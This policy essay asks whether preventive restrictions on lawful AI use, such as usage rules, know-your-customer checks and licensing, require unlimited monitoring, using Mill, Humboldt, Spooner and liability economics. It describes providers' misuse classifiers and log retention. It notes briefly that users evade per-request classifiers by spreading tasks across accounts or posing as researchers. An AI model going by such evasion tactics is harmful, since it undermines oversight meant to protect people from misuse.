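# Restricting lawful uses of general-purpose AI because of predicted harm: does prevention require unlimited monitoring?

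## What it means to restrict a lawful act because of predicted harm

General-purpose AI models are programs that perform many kinds of tasks on request, from drafting letters to writing and debugging software. The same skill can serve good and bad ends, so governments and AI companies restrict some lawful uses of these models before anyone is harmed, because they predict that harm would otherwise follow. An old liberal objection, associated with Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, is that such rules have no natural stopping point and that enforcing them requires unlimited monitoring of private conduct. Whether the objection applies to AI depends on what someone must observe to enforce each restriction.

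The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes two people who send a model the same request for help mapping a network's exposed services, meaning the programs that answer connections from outside. One is on a red team working for a rural hospital system, attacking its network with its consent to find weak points. The other belongs to a ransomware crew, which breaks into networks, encrypts the files and demands payment for the key. Neither has hurt anyone yet. A rule based only on the request will block both or allow both, so treating them differently requires knowing more about who is asking.

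### Four grounds for a rule

The clearest reason to restrict an act is that it has already caused harm, as when the crew has encrypted the hospital's records and the wards have gone back to paper. Attempted harm is the next clearest reason, as when the crew launches its program but the hospital's defences stop it. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Criminalizing Endangerment* (2005), describes attempts as failed attacks. On his account, an attacker must intend harm and must have begun to carry out the attack, not just prepared for it.

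A person can directly endanger others without ill will. Duff defines endangering someone as creating a significant risk of harm to them, and a risk is significant if it gives a reason not to act in that way, or to take precautions. By this definition, a tester endangers patients by running a heavy scan on the machines that run a hospital's drug pumps, knowing it may crash them. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, add that driving round a blind corner on the wrong side is dangerous even if the road beyond turns out to be empty, because the driver took the chance that it was not.

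The last category is acts that merely tend to lead to harm. Such an act neither injures nor endangers anyone itself, but acts of its type make later harm more likely, often because somebody else then makes a bad choice. Duff and Marshall take their examples from drink-driving and gun ownership. A law against driving while unfit through drink punishes dangerous driving, but a law against driving above a set blood alcohol level also covers a driver who knows, perhaps from tests, that this level leaves her driving unimpaired. Similarly, a gun owner who never applied for a licence breaks the law even if he is as safe as any licensed owner. Legislators still have a reason to write such rules, because a general duty not to make harm too easy for others would leave people guessing what it required.

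The request to map the network falls under tendency for both users. This is obvious for the tester, but on Duff's account the crew member has not attacked anyone either, since he is still preparing. Duff holds that even a person likely to commit violent crimes endangers others only once he begins to act on that disposition. A prosecutor who could prove the crew's plan might charge conspiracy, but the prompt alone is not proof of a plan. A rule that forbids the prompt is therefore based on tendency, since it restricts an act that is harmless in itself because acts of that kind make later harm more likely.

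Philosophers disagree about whether predicted harm can ever be enough to justify banning a lawful act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* distinguishes two principles, both called "the harm principle". Under the harmful conduct principle, a state may make an act a crime only if the act is harmful or unreasonably risks harm. Under the harm prevention principle, it may do so only if the ban is necessary to prevent harm and does no disproportionate harm of its own. Many people keep guns safely, so a ban on possession fails the first test, but it could pass the second if it saved enough lives. The same would be true of a ban on network-mapping prompts. Duff and Marshall treat harm prevention as a reason to regulate, but they would make a breach of the regulation a crime only where the breach is wrongful.

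The encyclopedia lists gross invasions of privacy from enforcement among the reasons for leaving some wrongs out of the criminal law altogether. If a ban on certain prompts works only when somebody reads everyone's prompts, that intrusion should be weighed against the harm the ban prevents.

### Before the harm or after it

An ex ante restriction applies before any harm has occurred. Ex post liability punishes people or makes them pay damages for harm that has already happened. A speeding fine is ex ante, even though it comes after the offence, because the police don't have to wait for a crash to issue it.

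Regulating an act before it causes harm can require far more inspection than imposing liability afterward. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), Steven Shavell uses the example of sprinklers in restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500, and a regulator who inspects every restaurant spends that on each. Under a negligence rule, owners install sprinklers because going without would expose them to an expected $4,000 in damages. A court checks for sprinklers only after a fire, so it spends $500 on 1% of restaurants, an average of $5 per restaurant.

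Random inspection would save the regulator money, but Shavell finds that liability keeps its advantage. As more owners comply, courts have fewer fires to investigate, while the regulator must keep inspecting at the same rate to maintain compliance.

Shavell was comparing costs in dollars, but his figures also show how many inspections each approach requires. If 1,000 restaurants all have sprinklers, full inspection means examining all 1,000, while the liability rule means examining about ten. This difference is the economic side of the worry about surveillance, because enforcing a preventive rule means inspecting people who have harmed nobody, and their good behaviour does not reduce the need to inspect them.

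The model assumes, however, that whoever causes a fire can pay for it and that courts judge without error. Shavell accepts that regulation may work better where injurers lack the money or where causation is hard to establish. The earlier *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether he might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. A security firm that employs testers has assets and can be found, so the threat of a lawsuit will probably keep it careful. A ransomware crew may be anonymous and abroad, and could hardly compensate the patients harmed when its attack closes a hospital. Liability is weakest against the people whom AI restrictions mainly aim to stop, which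 is a large part of the case for acting before harm occurs.

A state or a company can impose a restriction. A statute binds everyone in its territory and is enforced by fines or prison. A term set by a provider, the company that offers a model, is part of a contract. The provider can refuse a request or close an account, and the customer can look for another supplier. Duff and Marshall note that Mill's principle covers any political or even social coercion, whereas Joel Feinberg, who restated it in the 1980s, wrote only about penal legislation. A provider's terms could therefore raise a question under Mill's principle that does not arise under Feinberg's. State and company restrictions are harder to distinguish when a law obliges providers to police their customers, because the company then monitors them on the state's orders.

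### What a provider already handles

What follows depends on where a model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so every request passes through the provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used.

Suppose the hospital tester uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. She needs an account, which ties her requests to her contact details and, if she pays, her payment method. A misuse classifier, a program that scores text for signs of prohibited use, may check her prompt. The model itself can also refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. If nothing blocks the request, the model answers, and a classifier may score the answer too.

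*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes these defences from the perspective of a developer, Google DeepMind. It defines misuse as a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. This definition depends on intent, which the tester's prompt and the criminal's prompt do not reveal. The paper's detection methods are classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activity, and manual audits of the model's outputs.

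OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that it generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which other programs call a model. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, and for longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect the service or third parties. Some customers get approval for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of these logs. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this exclusion for particular models and customers when investigating or preventing severe risks, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers have flagged. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

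Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise stores API customers' data for 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* For consumers, *How long do you store my data?* says that the company normally removes a deleted chat from back-end storage within 30 days, but may keep text flagged by a classifier for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If a classifier wrongly flags the hospital tester, a record of her work may last far longer than she expects.

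Scoring requests one at a time misses some misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intent often becomes clear only across several interactions, and that people can spread a task over several accounts or disguise it as research. A request to map a network is weak evidence of harmful intent, but the evidence is much stronger if requests to disable the network's backups and draft a ransom note follow. Without the ransom note, a thorough red team's requests might look much the same. To catch such patterns, OpenAI designed an automated review that compares related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in encrypted storage to which only the customer holds the keys. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but its staff do not see the text unless the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI presented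 this in August 2026 as a preview under test with early customers, so the announcement shows that the design is possible but not how well it catches misuse.

A provider of hosted models thus handles users' identity and content before any law requires it to. The important feature of a new rule is how much observation it adds. When an open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, none of these steps exists unless the user sets it up, so a rule that relied on them could not be applied there.

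### Three measures for AI

A usage restriction limits what people may use a model for. The provider can write it into its terms, or a legislature can enact it. A typical restriction is "No help with breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission." Applying it depends on whether the owner gave permission, which the prompt may not show.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a term from banking, requires a seller to verify who a customer is. Stronger forms also require the seller to assess what the customer wants the product for and to watch for suspicious activity afterwards. In the example, a simple KYC rule would give the provider both people's names. A stronger one would require it to ask them what they were doing and compare their answers with their later use. The Cato Institute opposes broad KYC duties but accepts them when a developer gives a small set of partners early access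 to its most capable systems.

Licensing of access requires official permission before a developer may offer a model or before a person may use one. A licence for developers need not involve monitoring users, though the licensing authority could make monitoring a condition. A licence for users would require the hospital tester to get an official's permission before she typed anything. Vetted access is a private counterpart, in which providers give stronger or less restricted capabilities only to customers they have checked. Shah and colleagues include vetted access among their defences against misuse.

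### How to measure monitoring, and what "unbounded" means

"Surveillance" covers practices as different as a doorman checking a pass and a police force opening mail. We can compare them more exactly using four measures.

| Measure | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct somebody observes | One person under suspicion | Every user of the service |
| What the observer records | Identity alone | Patterns of use, or the full text of prompts and answers |
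| Who sees the record | A program that reports only a category and a severity | The provider's staff, or the police |
| How long the record lasts | Until the provider has processed the request | Several years |

A rule can be broad on one measure and narrow on another. A misuse classifier that scores every prompt is a form of general monitoring because it observes all users, whether or not they are suspected of anything. It can still be narrow on the other measures if the provider discards each prompt immediately and no employee reads it. An identity check at sign-up records a name but no conversations. The measures also interact, since a name and a prompt reveal more when linked than when kept in separate files.

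The objection that preventive rules lead to unlimited monitoring can mean two things, which call for different evidence. One is that monitoring has no limit in principle, because nothing in the reason for the rule determines when watching should stop. If any tendency to cause harm justifies observation, and every act has some such tendency, then no act is exempt. Only argument can establish or refute this claim. The other is that monitoring expands in practice beyond its original limits, as when a duty to check names becomes a duty to read messages, or 30 days of storage become five years. Whether this happens has to be checked against the historical record, and the answer may differ from one country or company to another.

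A rule may expand through amendment even if its text sets a clear limit, and a rule whose rationale has no limit may stay small because wider enforcement costs too much. Monitoring can also be scaled back. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it, under pressure from business customers. Those customers could switch to another provider, but that threat is much weaker when a statute imposes the same duty on every provider.

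## The argument that preventive rules have no stopping point

The claim that monitoring has no limit in principle is much older than computers. It comes from Humboldt, Mill and the American lawyer Lysander Spooner, though all three accepted some preventive measures.

### Humboldt, Mill and Spooner

Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, wrote *The Sphere and Duties of Government* in the early 1790s. Its tenth chapter discusses "police laws", which aim to prevent violations of rights. Some restrict acts whose immediate consequences endanger other people's rights, others limit acts that usually end in lawbreaking, and the rest protect the state's ability to function. A tendency-based rule is closest to the second kind. But most people who ask a model to map a network are probably not criminals, so a ban on such requests would go further than limiting acts that usually end in lawbreaking.

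Humboldt also would let the state prevent only acts that deprive someone of property or freedom without their consent, not those that merely disadvantage or offend. He would not let it ban an argument because it might mislead people, since listeners can use their own reason to resist it. He then asks whether the mere possibility of a violation can justify a restriction, or whether the violation must follow necessarily from the act. He thinks the looser standard threatens freedom and the stricter one threatens security, so the state needs a standard between the two.

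He admits, however, that he cannot define that path in general terms, and he calls all calculations of probability "eminently fallacious". He accepts that the state must sometimes restrict acts that are harmless in themselves. He tells lawmakers to weigh the likelihood and extent of the injury against the loss of freedom, but leaves them to decide where to stop.

The best-known version of this worry is in Mill's discussion of the sale of poisons in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill calls precautions against crime an undisputed function of government, but he thinks the power to prevent is far easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate freedom could be represented "as increasing the facilities for some form or other of delinquency". He adds that this description would be fair, which makes the warning stronger. A legislator who wants to restrict an innocent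 activity can nearly always point to a real danger, such as the use of ladders by burglars or of chemistry lessons by poisoners.

Mill still lets the authorities, or anyone else, stop a person who is evidently preparing a crime. He would accept a ban on poisons if murder were their only use. Because they also have useful purposes, he prefers that sellers record who buys them and why.

Spooner's *Vices Are Not Crimes* (1875) adds a demand for consistency. Spooner defines vices as acts that harm a man's own person or property, and crimes as acts that harm someone else's. Everyone has vices, he says, so a government that punishes any of them must punish them all, which would put everyone in prison and leave no one outside to lock the doors. He knows that no one proposes this. Reformers want to punish only the few vices they consider grossest, which he calls tyrannical because they punish other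 people's vices while exempting their own.

This argument covers only self-harm. A government could leave every vice alone and still restrict acts that lead people to harm others, as most AI restrictions aim to do. Spooner's opponents made a similar point when they said that drink filled the prisons with criminals. He answers them mainly with claims of fact. He says that greed and ambition cause the worst crimes, and that professional burglars and swindlers stay sober because their work requires it. He doubts that Massachusetts, with a million and a half people, has even 150 prisoners whose crimes against others came from drink, but he gives no records to support this figure. By arguing about the number, he also lets opponents reply that a much larger number would justify the ban.

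Spooner's answer in principle is to accept restrictions based on direct danger and reject restrictions on everyone based on what some people may do. He says the government may restrain a man whom drink makes dangerous, and may punish anyone who sells him liquor with reason to know the danger. But it must prove both facts in each case, and thousands of harmless customers keep their right to buy. He also accepts that gunpowder in a city is dangerous, because a fire may set it off.

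Another of Spooner's arguments is closer to the dispute about AI. His opponents said that drink tends to make people poor and that taxpayers then have to support them, so the harm falls on others. Spooner replies that if the government may ban one innocent act because it tends to cause poverty, it may and must ban every other act that tends to. It would then have "to look into every man's private affairs" and judge each person's spending. He imagines people so busy watching, trying and jailing one another over their purchases that nobody has time to produce anything.

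### The scope argument

Spooner's reply combines a claim about how many acts a preventive rule could cover with a claim about how the government would enforce it. The claim about coverage is the scope argument:

1. A government may restrict an act that is harmless in itself if acts of that kind tend to lead to harm.
2. Almost every lawful act tends to lead to some harm.
3. A reason that justifies restricting one act justifies restricting every other act to which it applies.
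4. A government may therefore restrict almost any lawful act.

Anyone who defends tendency-based rules accepts some version of the premise that an act's harmful tendency can justify restricting it. Mill's warning supports the claim that almost every act has such a tendency, and Spooner insists that the premise be applied consistently. Spooner goes too far when he says that the government would be bound to restrict all these acts, because permission to restrict an act is not a duty to restrict it. But the weaker conclusion, that the government may restrict almost anything, is still worrying because it leaves people free only as long as officials choose to leave them alone.

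There is good evidence for Mill's part of the argument. *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) traces how Americans argued about drinking, drugs, pornography and sex. In the 1960s, liberals such as H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg used the harm principle to argue that the state should not punish acts that harmed nobody else. Their conservative opponents could answer that some acts were immoral enough to punish anyway. By the 1990s, many supporters of restriction had stopped appealing to morality and were claiming harm instead.

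In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their bars and liquor stores. Supporters cited crime and property values, and Mayor Richard Daley called it a quality-of-life issue. In New York, Mayor Rudolph Giuliani defended a crackdown on graffiti and public drinking on the theory that minor disorder leads to murder and robbery. In the 1980s, officials in several cities had moved against gay bathhouses, citing the spread of AIDS. Harcourt concludes that people could now make a serious claim of harm about practically every traditional moral offence, so requiring such a claim no longer ruled out any restrictions.

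This is close to what Mill predicted, but it has limits as evidence. Harcourt studied the arguments people made, and he says he does not claim that they caused legislators to pass the laws. He also chose activities that many people already disapproved of, so his cases don't show that governments went on to restrict widely accepted activities such as gardening or letter-writing.

One response is to demand better proof of harm. Harcourt notes that his own earlier statistical work on disorder and crime could support this demand by showing that researchers had not established the harm that Giuliani's policy was based on. Requiring better proof would remove some bad restrictions, but Harcourt thinks that most human activities involve some harm, so many would still be candidates for restriction. Another response is to blame only the person who commits the crime, as opponents of gun control do when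 they say that people kill people. That would stop the scope argument at its first step, but it would mean giving up all tendency-based rules.

Harcourt's account also points to a weakness in the argument. If nearly everything causes some harm, showing that an act is harmful no longer settles whether to restrict it. People have to compare harms, and the comparison can favour freedom. Opponents of American drug laws once called marijuana use a victimless crime, but by the 1990s they were arguing that the war on drugs did more damage than many of the drugs. Harcourt suggests that the collapse of the old principle may be beneficial, because it may lead people to replace broad bans with narrower remedies.

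The scope argument therefore works only if any tendency to cause harm is reason enough for a rule, however weak the tendency and however small the harm. Suppose a ransomware crew asks a model to correct the spelling in its ransom note, and then to write the program that will encrypt a hospital's files. Both answers help the crew, but the program helps far more. If any help at all is a reason to restrict, the government must restrict spelling correction too, but if the reason is a large increase in the chance of serious harm, it can consistently restrict only the program.

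Legislators routinely set workable limits on continuous scales, such as blood alcohol limits for drivers. Spooner would object that nobody can draw an accurate line on a matter of degree, as he says about vice. That is true of the exact line, but people can still distinguish a sober driver from one who can hardly stand.

It is harder to say who should estimate the tendency and how far to trust the estimate. The Cato Institute doubts that regulators and AI companies could separate especially risky cybersecurity work from the routine kind, and expects that fear of AI hacking would push governments to cover both. The institute made this prediction while arguing against know-your-customer rules, but a rule could plausibly spread this way. Officials could keep saying they restrict only high-risk uses while putting more and more uses in that category.

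Very large harms create another problem. Suppose that answering one kind of question raises the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in a million. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths, the same as for an act that raises the chance of a single death by one in ten. A government that considers only expected deaths could justify restricting an act that raises the chance of disaster very slightly, provided that the disaster is big enough. It might restrict answers to many ordinary questions about biology or chemistry on this basis. The scope argument regains much of its force for the gravest risks, unless the government also counts the harm to everyone else of losing the answers. Harcourt points out that the harm principle offers no method for this weighing. In his view, Mill, Hart and Feinberg limited the principle by relying on other values, such as human self-development and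 respect for persons.

### The enforcement argument

Even a rule with a narrow and well-chosen scope needs enforcing, and the second half of Spooner's reply concerns what that involves. He pictures the watching without explaining why a government would have to do so much of it. The missing steps are roughly these:

1. A tendency-based rule forbids acts that have no victim.
2. When an act has no victim, nobody complains to the authorities about it.
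3. Without complaints, the authorities can find offenders only through searches, informants or records.
4. These methods expose people who have harmed nobody, including many who have not broken the rule.
5. Enforcing a tendency-based rule therefore means watching people who have harmed nobody.

The argument rests mostly on the fact that preventive rules operate without a complainant. When a woman comes home to find her window broken and her jewellery gone, she calls the police, tells them where and roughly when the burglary happened, and lets them into her house. Her complaint starts the investigation and also limits it, because the police have a particular event to explain and usually no reason to search every other house in town.

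A heroin sale is different because the dealer and the customer both want it to happen and both want to keep it secret. To stop such sales, police must go looking for them. They can pay informants, pose as buyers, search cars and homes, tap telephones or ask banks for records. Since they don't know in advance who has bought heroin, they will examine some people who have not.

American wiretap figures fit this account. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that year. Drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 887 of the applications, or 51%, while homicide and assault accounted for about 6%. The longest federal tap that ended in 2025 ran for 330 days in a drug investigation. In another drug case, in Hampden, Massachusetts, officials intercepted 315,815 messages in 98 days. A tap can pick up anyone who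 contacts the suspect, including relatives and friends who have nothing to do with drugs.

The lack of a complainant in drug sales probably explains part of the difference. A murder leaves a body, and often a family that wants the police to find the killer. But drug sales are more common than murders, and large drug businesses depend on communication, so police would have reason to tap dealers' phones even if customers sometimes complained.

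The same figures are evidence against the idea that surveillance must keep growing as long as the ban lasts. Judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps in 2015, and the total fell by 58% over the next ten years. Drug wiretaps fell faster, from 3,292 to 887, though drug dealing remained a crime. Each wiretap needs a judge's order, which lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it.

This does not prove that surveillance declined overall, because the report covers only wiretaps. Police may have relied more on informants, searches or other records. They had reason to look for alternatives, because in 2025 officials failed to decipher the messages in 486 of the 525 wiretaps where they encountered encryption. Part of the latest fall came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before.

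Two of the argument's steps are too general. Some tendency-based offences happen in plain view, so a police officer at the roadside can catch a speeding driver without learning anything about her private life. And some seriously harmful acts produce no complaint. Customers who overpay because companies have secretly fixed prices may never find out, so investigators have to search for evidence as they do in drug cases. Complaints are missing in such cases because the acts are hidden, and many tendency-based rules, including rules about what people type to a model, happen to cover hidden acts.

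Authorities often enforce a ban without trying to catch nearly everyone who breaks it, although the argument for unlimited monitoring also assumes that they must. In *On Liberty*, Mill considers the case for banning public gambling-houses and grants that no amount of police power can eliminate them. On the view he describes, society should aim only to make the houses operate in secret, so that only people who look for them will find them. He finds considerable force in the case for a ban but does not commit himself to it. Difficulty of enforcement mattered even to the English judge Patrick Devlin, who argued for punishing immorality. Harcourt reports that Devlin thought some adultery as damaging to society as homosexuality or bigamy, but left it outside the criminal law because a ban would be too difficult to enforce.

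### Regulating the seller instead

Authorities can sometimes avoid watching users by regulating suppliers. The enforcement argument therefore holds only if there is no point of sale or supply to regulate. Chicago's dry votes closed bars and liquor stores, but residents could still drink at home. An inspector could check whether a store was open without knowing what anyone nearby kept at home. Mill likewise wanted to license places that sold alcohol for drinking on the spot, set their opening hours, and withdraw the licence if the keeper repeatedly allowed breaches of the peace.

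Supply rules can restrict liberty even when they require little surveillance. Mill opposed the Maine Law, a ban on alcohol sales that began in Maine, because it took away the buyer's freedom to drink. Spooner rejected such bans because he regarded the seller as at most the drinker's accomplice, and thought it absurd to punish an accomplice when the drinker had committed no crime.

A total ban on supply can also bring surveillance back. Inspectors can easily find a licensed shop because it has an address and a named owner, who risks losing the licence. When the government bans all sales, the remaining sellers have to hide, and police return to informants and wiretaps. The enforcement argument is stronger against a complete prohibition than against rules for a trade that stays legal.

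But rules for a lawful business can require it to watch its customers. In San Francisco, court-ordered rules required the bathhouses that reopened in 1985 to take the doors off private cubicles, hire employees to monitor customers and expel anyone they saw engaging in high-risk sex. New York later let bathhouses reopen on condition that they had no private rooms closed to continuous visual inspection. Harcourt uses these cases to show how claims of harm replaced claims about morality. They are also a warning about supply rules, because the authorities regulated the businesses by making them watch their customers' most private conduct.

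The liquor store and the bathhouse differ in where the risky act takes place. The store's customers drink somewhere else, so a rule for the shop can leave the drinking unobserved. The bathhouse owner provides the room, so a rule about what happens there requires someone to look. The provider of a hosted model can be in either position, depending on the rule. A rule about who may open an account is like the liquor licence, because the provider can check customers at the start and need not read anything afterwards. A rule about what customers may ask is more like the bathhouse rules, because the forbidden act takes place on the provider's computers and a person or program has to examine the request.

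## The case for preventive rules with limits

Mill's warning about prevention appears in his discussion of how to regulate poison, where he recommends a mild measure. Arsenic can be used to kill rats or to commit murder, so he looks for a rule that hinders murderers without getting in the way of householders.

### Mill's poison register

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill rejects a ban on selling poisons because it would stop lawful buyers as well as criminals. He accepts a warning label because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because that would always make poisons more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for lawful uses.

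Mill prefers a written record made when the poison is sold. The seller would ask what the poison was for and record the answer, along with the exact time, the buyer's name and address, and the quality and quantity sold. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to witness the sale. Mill borrows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's term for this, "preappointed evidence", which means evidence that people must create in advance in case it is needed later. Signatures and witnesses on a contract, for example, make a fake contract much harder to pass off without stopping anyone from making a genuine one. Mill thought a poison register would similarly make it difficult to misuse poison without detection, while hardly troubling honest buyers.

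According to the enforcement argument, authorities who ban an act that has no victim must go looking for offenders. The register avoids this because the police need it only once there is a victim. Suppose the chemists in a town sell poison 2,000 times a year, and one resident dies of arsenic. The police can ask who bought arsenic nearby in the month before the death, and may have to read thirty entries, leaving the other 1,970 unread. An officer who stood in each shop and followed customers home would have to judge all 2,000 buyers to find the one who mattered, and would learn much about the others that the register doesn't record.

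Such a register still covers every buyer, suspected or not, but it records little, and only the shopkeeper needs to see it until a crime occurs. Mill gives no date for destroying it. The register records only the sale, while the logs that AI providers keep of prompts and answers record what the customer did with the product.

The register has weak points. A buyer can give a false name, which is probably one reason Mill wanted a witness, and the register will not deter a buyer who does not mind being caught. People can also use it to look into a particular person. An officer who already suspects a man, for whatever reason, can look up his name and read what he said he wanted, and so can a jealous spouse who knows the shopkeeper. When every shop kept its own paper book, searching a whole city this way would have taken days. A computer can do it in seconds, so a modern register needs a rule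 about who may search it and why, which Mill did not supply.

Mill also allows closer supervision of people whose own conduct justifies it. He thought the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but that a court could place a man convicted of violence while drunk under a restriction that applied only to him, with a penalty if he was found drunk again. This leaves everyone else free to drink, but it does not prevent a first offence.

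### Humboldt's test

Mill explains how to regulate poison, but he does not say how dangerous a product must be before it needs a register. Humboldt addresses that more general question in *The Sphere and Duties of Government* by weighing the probability and extent of an injury against the loss of freedom.

For example, a fireworks maker who stores gunpowder in a terraced house may never have an explosion, but a single one could kill the neighbours. If he moved the powder to a shed outside town, he would have to pay some rent and walk there every day. Under Humboldt's test, the state could make him move it. A ban on candles might prevent more fires, but it would be much harder to justify because, at least in Humboldt's day, it would have taken away most people's light after dark.

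Humboldt also explains why the state cannot wait to see who is careless. Officials have to judge from external signs, so they cannot rely on each person to foresee the danger and take care. The same difficulty arises with the request to map a hospital's network.

Humboldt adds conditions that make his test stricter than weighing costs against benefits. Past experience and present circumstances must both show that the restriction is indispensable, and lawmakers should pay more attention to the particular circumstances than to general cases. A restriction also loses its justification once the reason for it is gone. If a danger affects only one village and the villagers unanimously ask the state to lift the rule, the state must do so and punish only the injuries people then cause deliberately or through their own fault. He thinks it even better for neighbours to agree among themselves where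 and when anyone may carry on a dangerous trade.

He had a light measure in mind. For example, the state may examine doctors and lawyers who volunteer and announce who has passed, but it may not stop the others from practising or stop patients and clients from going to them.

The demand for past experience is hard to meet when the harm has never happened. Feinberg's *Social Philosophy* describes a similar demand from the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed suppressing obscene books and pictures unless they created a clear and present danger of a substantial evil. The ACLU found far too little evidence that obscenity did so, but it would have changed its position if the evidence had accumulated. Waiting for evidence about books is fairly safe, because any harm they do is probably gradual and researchers can study it as it appears. With an attack that could kill thousands of people,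 the first convincing evidence may be the attack itself. A strict demand for past experience blocks speculative rules, but it also blocks every rule against a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### When the threat of a lawsuit fails

Shavell's four conditions for choosing between regulation and liability help identify more exactly when waiting is a mistake. One condition is who knows more about the risks. If a firm understands the risks of its work better than any official does, liability lets it use that knowledge, whereas a regulator would have to write rules with less information. If officials know more, perhaps because they see accident reports from the whole industry, regulation has the advantage.

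Liability usually costs less to administer, as with the restaurant sprinklers. But it works less well when the injurer cannot pay for the damage or may escape suit. Shavell concludes that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents that lead to lawsuits, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints.

An example shows how far private and public interests can diverge. Suppose a small firm has $100,000, and its work has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If the harm occurs, the firm has a 50% chance of being held liable in court.

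- Expected harm: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million.
- Expected liability: 1% × 50% × $100,000 = $500.

A $1,000 precaution that removes the risk would spare society $10 million of expected harm. But it would save the firm only $500, so a firm that considers only money will not take the precaution.

Better detective work would hardly help. Even if a court were certain to hold the firm liable, its expected liability would rise only to $1,000, the price of the precaution. The firm's lack of money reduces its expected liability by a factor of 10,000, while its chance of escape only halves it. Mill's register has the same limit, because it makes a culprit easier to find but doesn't increase what the culprit can pay. Prison helps because people without money can still lose their freedom. But a prison sentence can't grow in proportion to a billion-dollar loss, and it doesn't deter an attacker who expects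 to die.

One objection is that the 1% is made up. Insurers can estimate the risk of a kitchen fire from records of thousands of fires, but no such records exist for a new kind of attack. Humboldt had the same doubt when he called calculations of probability fallacious.

How much an error in the estimate matters depends on what the precaution costs. The $1,000 precaution is worth taking unless the true chance of disaster is below one in a million, so it would still be worthwhile if the estimate were 10,000 times too high. A $5 million precaution stops being worthwhile if the estimate is more than twice too high. Very poor estimates can therefore justify cheap measures, but not expensive ones.

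A cheap precaution becomes expensive, however, when the government has to impose it on everyone. Suppose only one firm in 10,000 carries the risk and nobody can tell which. Making all of them take the precaution costs $10 million, the same as the harm it is expected to prevent. Any burden these figures leave out, such as the intrusion on 9,999 harmless firms, then means the rule does more harm than good. The government could reduce the cost by finding out which firms are dangerous, but it would have to investigate them first.

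### Remote harms and preventive justice

Calculations like these can justify restricting one person because of what somebody else may do. The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch addressed this problem in a 1996 essay on "remote" harms, which occur only after some further event, often another person's decision. He argued that lawmakers must show both that the eventual harm is serious and likely and that they can fairly attribute it to the person they propose to punish. When a harm depends on somebody else's free choice, whoever made that choice normally bears the blame. Another person may share the blame if he encouraged or assisted the choice, or had a special duty to guard against it.

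On this view, a chemist who sells arsenic to a man muttering about his wife may deserve punishment, but one who sells it to an apparently ordinary customer does not, even if both customers commit murder. Likewise, the hospital's tester does not share the blame for a ransomware attack just because she once typed the same request as the attacker.

Fair imputation is a useful limit on punishment but a much weaker one on surveillance, because it concerns whom the state may blame, and the state can watch people without blaming them for anything. Writing a customer's name in a register doesn't accuse him of anything, and a misuse classifier can score a million prompts without anyone being charged.

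In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examine measures, including detention and court orders, that states use to prevent harm without calling them punishment. They accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but argue for principled limits on coercion used for this purpose. In their view, the state should start by presuming that people are harmless. It should take away a person's liberty only to avert a substantial risk of serious harm, and only by the least restrictive means that will work. The person should also have procedural protections, such as the chance to challenge the decision and have it reviewed.

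Officials can stretch words like "serious" and "substantial". The requirement to use the least restrictive means also allows more intrusion when the aim is more ambitious. If a government wants to catch most bomb-makers, it may be enough for shopkeepers to report odd customers. If it insists on catching every one, it can claim that only the most intrusive measure will work, so the requirement constrains it only if somebody also questions that aim.

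Weighing the loss of privacy has a similar weakness. Feinberg argued that to deter private immorality, the police would need to be able to look into the locked rooms of anyone's home. He thought this loss of privacy far too great when the state would gain only outward conformity to the community's moral standards. His conclusion depends on how little the state would gain. If a locked room might contain a bomb, the same weighing could favour the search. Proportionality therefore sets no fixed limit on surveillance, so legislators have to set one in the rule itself, for instance by listing what sellers must record and how long they must keep it.

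### Explosives precursors

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is a preventive rule with limits. It covers explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also use to make homemade bombs. As adopted, it listed eighteen substances in two groups of nine.

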